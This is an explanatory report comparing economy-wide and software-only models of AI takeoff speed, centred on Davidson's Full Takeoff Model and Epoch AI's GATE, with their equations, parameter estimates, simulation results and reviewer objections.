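# Economy-wide and software-only models of AI takeoff speed

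## What takeoff models calculate and what each kind leaves fixed

A takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) would advance once AI does much of the work of improving AI. In some models, this period of advance, called takeoff, starts when AI can do a limited share of the economy's cognitive work and ends when it can do all of it. In others, it starts when AI matches human researchers and ends when AI far surpasses them. Researchers have built two kinds of model. In economy-wide models, chips, investment and economic output all respond as AI improves. Software-only models hold the stock of chips fixed and include only one process, in which better AI writes better AI software. The predicted takeoffs last from months to many years.

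At its simplest, the length of a takeoff is a distance divided by a speed. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which introduced the economy-wide Full Takeoff Model, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. The 20% is a judgement call. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because one success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high, because by then AI might already have transformed the economy. The distance is how much more training the 100% AI needs than the 20% AI. A slide presentation of the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives a median distance of about 3.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and a speed of about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff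 lasts roughly three years. The main reason to use a simulation is that the speed changes during takeoff, as AI developed along the way helps with the remaining progress.

### Software, computing power and effective compute

AI developers improve their systems by using more or better chips and by getting more out of the chips they have. "Software" covers everything in the second group: algorithms, training data, methods of refining a model after its main training, and the tools that surround it in use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the performance of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as a fixed target to show how much software alone can do. Algorithmic progress cut the training needed to reach that target by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. That figure leaves out gains at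 tasks GPT-2 could not do at all.

Computing power, or "compute", has three separate uses in these models. Training compute produces an AI model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs finished AI models, including any that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments.

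Effective compute combines chips and software in one number. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The Open Philanthropy report has the example of a computing operation that is worth ten times as much with 2025 software as with 2020 software. For a training run of 10²⁵ operations, that means:

- with 2020 software: 10²⁵ operations × 1 = 10²⁵ units of effective compute
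- with 2025 software: 10²⁵ operations × 10 = 10²⁶ units of effective compute

A developer stuck with the 2020 software could reach the second figure by using ten times as much physical compute. Physical compute is the number of operations a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars spent. Effective compute is therefore the product of software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent, and its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. In the decade before the slide presentation, spending on the largest training runs contributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper compute 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4.

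The definition rests on the strong assumption that better software and more chips are interchangeable. The Open Philanthropy report assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps a very large one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that all later research only reduces that amount. This framework cannot represent a discovery that makes possible something no amount of compute could have achieved without it.

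### The feedback loops

A feedback loop is any chain of steps by which better AI leads to still better AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the first three loops below, though they acknowledge that the number is somewhat arbitrary. Economists add the fourth.

- **Software.** Better AI does more research on algorithms and data, the research improves the software, and the software makes better AI.
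- **Chip technology.** Better AI does more of the design and research work of semiconductor companies, each chip performs more operations, and the extra compute makes better AI.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run more chip factories, the number of chips rises, and the extra compute makes better AI.
- **Investment.** Better AI raises economic output, part of the output pays for more chips, and the chips make better AI.

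The investment loop can run without any improvement in software. It can also run on a smaller scale than a national economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can mean the revenue of a single AI company, which buys more chips as its products improve, and that this is clearly happening already.

Software-only models contain only the first loop. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, hold compute fixed from the day AI takes over all AI research. They call this conservative, since chip supplies would probably keep growing and add to progress. Another reason to hold compute fixed is that training a new model takes about three months while building a chip factory takes years, so the software loop could run many times before the production loop finished once. Compute still matters because experiments need it, and a fixed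 stock has to serve a growing number of AI researchers.

The Full Takeoff Model includes the software, chip-technology and investment loops. *GATE* (2025), an economy-wide model on a platform run by the research institute Epoch AI, centres on investment and calculates how it becomes effective compute, which then automates tasks. Even these models leave a good deal fixed. The Open Philanthropy report does not count data as a separate input. It also ignores the delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work, and so makes takeoff look faster than it would be.

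### Where the equations come from

Progress around a feedback loop does not necessarily speed up. I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea in 1965, thought it would. He wrote that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Later economics gave grounds for doubt. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, criticized models in which a larger research effort permanently speeds up growth, because the record of industrial economies contradicted that prediction, and proposed a version in which ideas get harder to find. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put AI into an equation of this kind and found that if machines replace people in every research task, incomes can become infinite at a finite date.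 The emphasis on compute came from separate work. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to forecast transformative AI (TAI) from the amount of computation needed to train it. Epoch AI summarizes this approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Davidson combined the two approaches in his report. He kept Cotra's range of training requirements, allowed for greater spending and for AI's help with research, and got a median date for human-level AI of 2043 instead of 2053.

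### The idea production function

Jones's equation, or something close to it, sits inside most takeoff models. Economists call it an idea production function:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of a technology, in this case AI software, and $\dot{A}$ ("A-dot") is how much it rises per unit of time. $R$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and $\delta$ (delta) is a constant for how productive that effort is.

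The two exponents do most of the work. Lambda ($\lambda$) measures how well research can proceed in parallel. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress; if it is 0.6, they make only about one and a half times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Beta ($\beta$) measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the proportional growth rate:

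$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive beta, growth slows as $A$ rises. For growth to stay steady, $R^{\lambda}$ must grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so research effort must keep expanding. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, $r$ equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. This means $r$ is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate $r$ from history, at least roughly, without knowing $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately.

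Now let AI do all the research. The effort is then the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run, which is the compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the software: $R = CA$. Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ fixed, each doubling of software doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. Progress therefore accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or equivalently if $r$ is greater than 1. If $r$ equals 1, growth is exponential, and if $r$ is less than 1, the growth rate falls.

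Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes the same point without exponents. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. Inputs then grow by 1% a round. Once inputs double to 400, output has to reach 40 to keep growth at 1%. If output reaches 80 instead, inputs grow by 2%, and the next doubling comes sooner even though it requires adding 400 units rather than 200.

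The two cases diverge over successive doublings of software, each of which takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. In this example, $\lambda$ is 0.6 in both cases and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of software | Months, with r = 1.5 (beta = 0.4) | Months, with r = 0.75 (beta = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 15.8 |
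| Fourth | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 20.9 |

Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little under six years in the first case and about twenty in the second. The size of $r$ matters as well as whether it is above or below 1. With $r$ at 1.2 and the same lambda, each doubling is only about 7% shorter than the last, an acceleration that would be hard to notice for some time. A value below 1 still allows a burst of fast progress, because the length of the first doubling is a separate assumption. If AI researchers shortened it from a year to a month, software could improve a great deal before progress slowed much.

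In the accelerating case, the intervals shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years, which is the mathematical "singularity". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the curve is meant to fit for a while and then fail as software nears some limit. Davidson and Houlden include the limit in their model by lowering $r$ a little with every doubling until it reaches zero. Ord also shows that the infinity depends partly on the choice of equation. In Jones's formula, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but if $\dot{A}$ were equal to $A\log(A)$, $A$ would grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

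These papers define $r$ differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on $A$, $1+\lambda-\beta$, while this report uses it for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, so the first column of the table has an $r$ of 1.2 in his notation and 1.5 here. Both versions equal 1 when $\lambda=\beta$. Davidson and Houlden also use the ratio, but they reduce $\lambda$ before dividing, because research effort in their model combines the labour of AI researchers with experiment compute, and only the labour grows.

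In the derivation above, software "doubles" when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord remarks that this describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, since the researchers become more numerous but no more capable. Davidson and Houlden try to account for gains in ability by estimating how many extra copies would speed up research by the same amount. They acknowledge that this conversion is speculative, and it doubles the value of $r$ that they would otherwise take from efficiency data.

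The threshold of 1 applies to the software loop running alone. In an economy-wide model, $C$ grows too, partly because AI has already improved chip design and raised output. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition, which is that growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Software progress with an $r$ below 1 can therefore slow down in a software-only model but still contribute to an acceleration in an economy-wide one.

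## The Full Takeoff Model, an economy simulated step by step

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the Full Takeoff Model to simulate a world economy in which AI takes over cognitive work task by task, including AI research and chip research. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations, and built a website where visitors can enter their own assumptions. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the website.

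A cognitive task here is any part of a job that a person does with their brain or could do remotely. For a plumber, that includes working out what is wrong with the pipes. A task's economic value is what people earned by doing it in 2020. AI can "readily automate" a task if it could do the work profitably after at most a year of adjusting workflows, and if there are enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task. Businesses don't need to have switched to AI yet, so the durations below describe what AI could do, and its effect on output might come years later.

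### One time step

Every time step follows the same sequence:

1. Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run from current spending, chips and software.
2. Look up which tasks an AI trained with that much effective compute can do. In Davidson's best guess, the equivalent of 10³² operations with 2020 software is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them.
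3. Check that the world has enough chips to run AI on those tasks in place of people.
4. Move the people who did the newly automated tasks to the remaining ones. Divide people, machines and AI among the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research.
5. Calculate economic output, the improvement in chips and the improvement in software.
6. Spend part of the larger output on more chips, more research and a larger training run, and begin again.

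The largest training run matters most in this sequence. A shortage of chips to run AI rarely delays automation because, by Davidson's best guesses, a world able to train an AI with 10³⁶ operations could run about 10 trillion copies of it. The training thresholds between 20% and 100% are much less certain. Davidson calls his way of filling them in "pretty hacky" in *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind the summary.

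The model calculates improvements in chips and software using the idea production function, which Davidson fitted to historical data. Cumulative spending on semiconductor research recently grew by about 5.4% a year, while the number of operations a dollar buys on graphics chips grew by 28% a year. Each doubling of cumulative spending therefore produced about 5.2 doublings in operations per dollar. In the simulation, this figure falls as chips approach physical limits.

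The record for software was much weaker. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, halved every 16 months, while research spending in computer vision grew by roughly 20% a year. That gives about 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending. Davidson used half that, 1.25, following Cotra's reasoning that researchers get quick feedback on an image benchmark but would get less on a kind of system nobody has built before.

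Better software can run on every existing chip at once, but a better chip design helps only as factories make the new chips. The model therefore tracks the stock of chips separately from each year's production.

### The three production functions

Goods production, hardware research and software research each have a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs as physical capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term. Labour and general productivity follow preset paths, and the simulation calculates the rest. A simplified version from Davidson's full text shows where AI enters:

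$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{goods and services:}\quad & Y = K^{0.5}\left(L^{1-f}C^{f}\right)^{0.5}\\
\text{hardware research:}\quad & I_H = K^{0.3}\left(L^{1-f}C^{f}\right)^{0.7}\\
\text{software research:}\quad & I_S = L^{1-f}C^{f}
\end{aligned}
$$

$K$ is physical capital, $L$ is the number of people, $C$ is the effective compute that runs AI workers, and $f$ is the automation share. Each activity has its own values for all four. When $f$ is 0, people do all the cognitive work, and when $f$ is 1, AI does all of it.

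The bracket grows at $(1-f)$ times the growth rate of $L$ plus $f$ times the growth rate of $C$. Davidson assumes effective compute grows by a round 100% a year and forecasts 25% growth for human effort in software research. AI's contribution, $f \times 100\%$, overtakes that 25% once AI does a quarter of the tasks. In goods production, the exponent of 0.5 halves AI's contribution, and AI needs to do about 45% of the tasks before it adds more to chip spending than rising human investment does. AI therefore speeds up research well before it adds much to chip spending.

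The simplified version makes it too easy for plentiful AI to compensate for scarce people. The full model uses a "constant elasticity of substitution" function, which allows for bottlenecks. With capital left out, it is

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $X_i$ is the amount of work done on task $i$ and $\rho$ (rho) sets how far work on one task can replace work on another. Davidson's best guess is $\rho = -0.5$, an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds.

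Suppose $L$ people divide their work evenly among all tasks, so that $Y = L$, and AI then takes over a fraction $f$ of the tasks. The people move to the remaining tasks and supply $L/(1-f)$ of work to each. If AI supplies the same amount to each of its tasks, output rises to $L/(1-f)$. If AI supplies unlimited work to its tasks, those tasks drop out of the integral because $\rho$ is negative, and output reaches $L/(1-f)^{1-1/\rho}$, which is $L/(1-f)^3$ for the best-guess value of $\rho$.

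| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only keeps pace | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same arithmetic applies to research. In the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023), Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of 1.3, and automating 40% by a factor of 1.8. Both guesses are close to the lower limit.

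Physical capital is another limit, because machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI working with today's capital would raise economic output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, compute for experiments plays this role instead of physical capital.

### The gap between 20% and 100%

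Davidson estimated the effective-compute gap between the 20% AI and the 100% AI at about four orders of magnitude and thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He based the estimate on several kinds of indirect evidence, each given a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed for the 100% AI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
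| AI of 2022 fell well short of 20% | Raises the starting point | 3 |
| Some tasks need much longer training episodes | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences in AI ability between domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with scale within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains of different sizes | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Human brains of different sizes | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

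The estimate from human brains shows how indirect this evidence is. Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 such steps, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If the training an AI needs rises with the square of its size, an AI ten times larger needs 100 times the training, which is the estimated gap. Davidson also gave the main objection, that AI does not improve along a single scale of intelligence. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do.

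AI's uneven abilities suggest that the gap is wide. Extrapolations from the GPT series suggested that language models would need about four orders of magnitude more training to pass 90% on the hardest of a set of benchmarks than on the easiest. Davidson lowered this to three to allow for more efficient training, then raised it to five because jobs differ from one another more than language benchmarks do. Past automation may have been similarly uneven, with machines taking over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in farming, by methods that came nowhere near automating the rest.

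But automating part of a job may save little work. For example, an AI that can write a presentation only from a specially formatted plan doesn't help much until it can also make the plan. If most jobs are like this, AI could be close to doing whole jobs before it does many useful parts of them.

The gap also depends on how much compute it takes to train the 100% AI, since it cannot be larger than the distance between current AI and the 100% AI. Davidson would choose a gap of two to three orders of magnitude if training the 100% AI took 10³⁰ operations, and five to six if it took 10³⁸ or more.

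### The wake-up in investment

How fast the world crosses the gap depends on spending. The model includes a "wake-up", when companies and governments recognise AI's value and start investing much faster. Its best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which Davidson equated with about $3 trillion a year of added output. When he made that estimate, investment in AI was in the tens of billions.

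After the wake-up, spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and spending on software research by 25% instead of 20%. World spending on AI chips grows by 22% a year. The share of the world's chips devoted to the largest training run doubles or triples each year until it reaches a cap of about 10%.

Davidson called these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The 22%, for example, is roughly the average of the midpoints of three ranges: 15% to 30% from revenue growth at the chipmaker TSMC, 20% to 30% from munitions production in the Second World War, and 10% to 25% from the time needed to build a chip factory.

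Faster growth in research spending takes a long time to speed up hardware progress, because progress depends on all the research done so far. If annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. The share of chips used in one training run can change much faster, and this produces many of the model's shortest takeoffs. One buyer could buy most of a leading chip company's output for a year and make the largest training run 100 times bigger, which would cross a gap of two orders of magnitude almost at once.

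The trigger and the growth rates are assumptions. Unlike GATE, the Full Takeoff Model has no investors who weigh the cost of a chip against the profit it might bring.

### From distance and speed to a duration

Dividing the gap by an average speed gives a first estimate without the simulation. With human investment alone, using a larger share of the world's chips covers about one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three, at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, bring the total to about eight years. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, the same method gives two to three years.

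The simulation handles investment in more detail and includes delays that the shortcut leaves out. With AI's own contribution switched off, it gives about 12 years. Letting AI do research and raise output cuts this to about five years.

To estimate a range of outcomes, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeated the simulation with 10,000 random draws of the inputs. Each input had an equal chance of falling between its conservative value and its best guess or between its best guess and its aggressive value. Some inputs were correlated; for instance, the gap tended to be wider when the 100% AI was harder to train. The analysis also redrew combinations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI and chip research, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

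| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, whole economy | Years from 20% to 100%, AI and chip research | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2029 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2032 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2043 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 2070 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 2100 or later |

The durations cover only the runs that reached full automation by 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives slightly higher medians of 3.6 years and 2045. Both pairs of medians are based on beliefs from 2023. They differ little compared with the spread in the table, where 10% of runs take less than ten months and 10% take more than 12 years.

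Takeoff lasts longer in AI and chip research than in the whole economy because it starts earlier. In many draws of the model's parameters, research is easier to automate than other work, so AI may already do most research tasks when it can do only 20% of tasks elsewhere.

The acceleration comes late. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.9 years for software and 21 years for world output. One year before, it is 0.2 years for software and 0.7 years for output. Davidson thought the output doubling times were too short, because the model includes no delay in deploying new AI. His best guess was that AI would far surpass people at nearly every cognitive task less than a year after full automation.

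### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI also moved one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. The training needed for the 100% AI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the size of the gap. The next largest effects came from the loss from doing research in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier research is to automate than other work, and how strongly unautomated tasks hold research back.

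A second Monte Carlo analysis used a median training requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶. This reduced the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7 and moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033. Doubling the returns to software research to 2.5 would bring the date forward by about three years and also shorten takeoff.

For a given training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff last longer but end at an earlier date, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and helps with research for longer.

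Epoch AI itself described this one-at-a-time analysis as "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer commenting on a draft explained that the effect of changing one input can depend on the values of the others, so holding those at their best guesses may give a misleading ranking. The reviewer asked for the average effect across many settings of the other inputs.

### Objections and Davidson's answers

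The same reviewer thought the gap was probably too small. The reviewer argued that it should reflect the distance between the easiest and hardest economically useful tasks, and that progress within a single domain such as Go is weak evidence of that distance. Several of the other estimates, including those from brain size, are lower limits, and the reviewer thought Davidson should have taken the largest of them instead of, in effect, averaging them. Davidson accepts that estimates from brains and from single domains leave out AI's uneven abilities, but still gives them weight. If the reviewer is right, the model's takeoffs are too short.

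Other objections point towards a faster takeoff. The model multiplies compute by software efficiency, so it assumes that a better algorithm gives the same percentage gain at any scale. The reviewer cited experiments in which transformers, the design behind current language models, gained more from extra compute than an older design did. If that trend continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, the gain from switching to transformers would be about 150 times larger than the model's method allows.

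The reviewer also thought a new trick might soon complete the path to full automation, such as a descendant of "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Davidson found specific arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing and put the chance of a substantial one near human level at about 6%. Step-by-step reasoning has since become standard in leading models, but AI still cannot do every cognitive task.

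More thinking time can also substitute for a larger training run. This option was off by default in the simulation, and the reviewer wanted it on because developers would obviously use it. Davidson agreed it could matter. He estimated it would lower the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, and bring the best-guess date forward by about five years.

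Davidson allowed for delays in putting AI to work partly by choosing a narrower gap, reasoning that tasks which take years to reorganise would not be automated much before the end. The reviewer replied that a real delay changes the shape of the curve as well as its length, because growth cannot keep accelerating towards infinity if every improvement has to wait some minimum time before anyone can use it. Davidson expected short delays in AI research and chip production, which have no customers to win over and face fewer rules, and longer ones in the rest of the economy.

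He also acknowledged that workers take time to change tasks. He made his forecast about 30% longer overall than the simulation's to allow for such frictions, and added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year to allow for sudden jumps. His median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

The reviewer's request for validation remains the hardest to meet. The suggestions included starting the model in 2012 to see whether it reproduced the next ten years, and identifying surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Reproducing 2012 to 2022 would be only weak evidence for the model, because Davidson based some of its inputs on that decade.

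### Inputs that events have overtaken

The starting values describe 2022, when the largest known training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and cost perhaps $10 million. Developers have since trained much larger models. Davidson put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year, which Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded in a single quarter of 2024. Investment is now growing faster than the model assumes it would before the wake-up, whether or not AI has reached the 6% threshold. The rule that AI could not yet automate 5% of AI and chip research also needs replacing.

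Software has progressed faster than Davidson's cautious assumption that efficiency would double about every two and a half years before the wake-up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 2.5-fold gain each year, which implies a doubling about every nine months, although their estimate is for the modest target of matching GPT-2. Davidson estimates that a more aggressive assumption about software would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

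Spending on AI research has also risen quickly, so faster progress does not by itself mean that software research has higher returns than he assumed.

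## GATE, an economy that chooses how much to invest in AI

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates how much a well-informed society would want to spend on AI each year, given what the spending will eventually bring, whereas spending in the Full Takeoff Model follows a set schedule. Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, along with a website where visitors can change its assumptions. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) by Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's developers.

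*GATE* has three modules that form a loop. Investment produces effective compute, which automates tasks. This automation raises output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

### From investment to effective compute

Effective compute is again the product of software and chips:

$$C = S\,\tilde{Q},\qquad \tilde{Q}=\left(\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{Q_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

$S$ is the efficiency of software, which starts at 1 in 2025. $Q$ is the stock of chips, measured by the operations it can perform in a year. $\tilde{Q}$ is the usable part of that stock, capped at $Q_{\max}$ because computing gives off heat. The default $Q_{\max}$ is 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, about ten orders of magnitude above the starting level, so the cap has little effect until late in a run.

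The stock grows as society buys chips and shrinks by 30% a year as they fail. Buying quickly costs more per chip, because factories, lithography machines and data centres are hard to add in a hurry. Economists call this an adjustment cost. Let $I_q$ be what a year's new chips would cost without it, and $H$ the operations per year that a dollar of chips provides. The actual bill is

$$I_Q=\frac{Q}{\chi\,a\,H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a\,I_q H}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

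By default $a$ is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory, and $\chi$ (chi), which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. The formula then gives these costs, as multiples of the price without adjustment costs:

| New chips in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost per chip | Cost of the last chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
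| 200% | 39 | 125 |

The price of chips more than doubles even when investment only replaces the ones that fail. Ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, is much easier to expand. Adding as much in one year as already exists raises the average cost by only half.

Better chips and better software come from research. Both follow the idea production function, with a ceiling added. For software, the equation is

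$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta\, I_S^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}\left(\frac{\log S_{\max}-\log S}{\log S_{\max}}\right)$$

where $I_S$ is spending on software research and $\theta$ (theta) is a constant that matches recent progress. The factor in brackets falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches the best that is possible. With the default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, this factor halves the growth rate once software has improved 100-fold. Epoch AI calls the limit "highly speculative" and considers values from 100 to a trillion. Chips have a similar equation, with room for operations per dollar to rise by five orders of magnitude.

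GATE measures research effort in money rather than in number of researchers, so AI helps research only by making society richer, not by doing research tasks itself. The default lambda is 0.14, which means that doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Epoch AI started from 0.4, an estimate for human labour in the development of the chess program Stockfish, and multiplied it by 0.35 because labour grows less than proportionately with spending.

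The documentation lists returns to research of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, the same as Davidson's. The paper is less clear about software because it gives a beta of 0.32, calculated from the lambda of 0.4 before the adjustment for money. With the adjusted lambda of 0.14, that beta implies returns of only 0.44.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

In GATE, society divides its effective compute between training AI and running it. The model treats all training as a single run that never stops. This simplification does little harm because training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total.

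GATE ranks all tasks, physical and cognitive, from easiest to hardest. AI can do the easiest 10% at the start. This share stays the same until training reaches about 10³⁰·⁶ operations, then rises by an equal amount with each further order of magnitude until it reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵, a central estimate from Cotra's report. Halfway across this gap of about six orders of magnitude, AI can do 55% of tasks.

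By default in GATE, running an AI with 100,000 times as much compute improves its abilities as much as using about 300 times as much compute to train it. An AI trained with only 10³⁴ operations could therefore do every task, but the hardest tasks would need 100,000 times as much compute to run as they would after full training.

The computation needed to run AI also depends on the task. Replacing one worker takes 10¹⁵ operations a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. The first figure is based on early software for reading printed characters, and the second on the human brain. GATE starts with 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI, enough to replace ten trillion workers on the easiest task or 10,000 on the hardest.

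### From tasks to output, and back to investment

The amount of work on an automated task is the number of people doing it plus the number of "digital workers", the AI equivalent. GATE combines tasks with the same kind of function as the Full Takeoff Model, but its default $\rho$ is −0.65 instead of −0.5, which makes unautomated tasks a slightly tighter bottleneck. Output is

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

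where $T$ is the combined labour of people and AI, $K$ is ordinary capital and $A$ is general productivity, which stays constant. Users can add land or natural resources as another input.

A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker in charge of the whole economy, then decides how to use the output. The planner maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-(\delta-g)t}\;\frac{c(t)^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\;dt$$

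where $c$ is consumption per person, $g$ is population growth and $\delta$ is a discount rate of 5% a year. The exponent $\eta$ (eta), 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar for someone who consumes ten times as much counts for about 1/28 as much. If AI is going to make everyone rich, this is a reason to consume more now. The planner invests heavily anyway, because the return on automation is larger still.

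No formula gives the best plan, so a computer searches for it. It starts with a guess at how to divide each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and each year's compute between training and running AI. It then repeatedly adjusts the guess to increase the value of all future consumption. With five free choices a year over about 160 years, a plan has about 800 numbers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the method as "clunky" and the optional settings as a source of unstable runs.

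By default, the planner has perfect foresight and knows from the start how much compute each task will need. Investment therefore jumps in the first year, before AI has added much to output.

### The default run and its variations

The planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output. *GATE*'s launch announcement gave a slightly lower figure, 20%. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Full automation would let AI do all their work, so achieving it sooner is worth an enormous amount.

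Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. To see how, suppose the automated share rises from 10% to 30% and AI labour on those tasks is unlimited. With the default $\rho$, output rises by a factor of about 1.5 even without any new capital. If this happens over two years, growth is 23% a year. If $\rho$ is −5, the strongest bottleneck Epoch AI considers, the factor is still 1.2.

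However, once AI can do every task, society can accumulate labour in the same way as capital, and with $A$ constant, the growth rate levels off instead of increasing without limit.

Epoch AI says four assumptions matter most: the training needed to automate everything, the share of the remaining distance over which automation takes place, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. The table shows these and some others that affect the results.

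| Assumption | Default | Range considered |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed for all tasks, in operations | 10³⁶·⁵ | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Share of the distance from the largest 2025 training run over which automation rises | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Substitution between tasks ($\rho$) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
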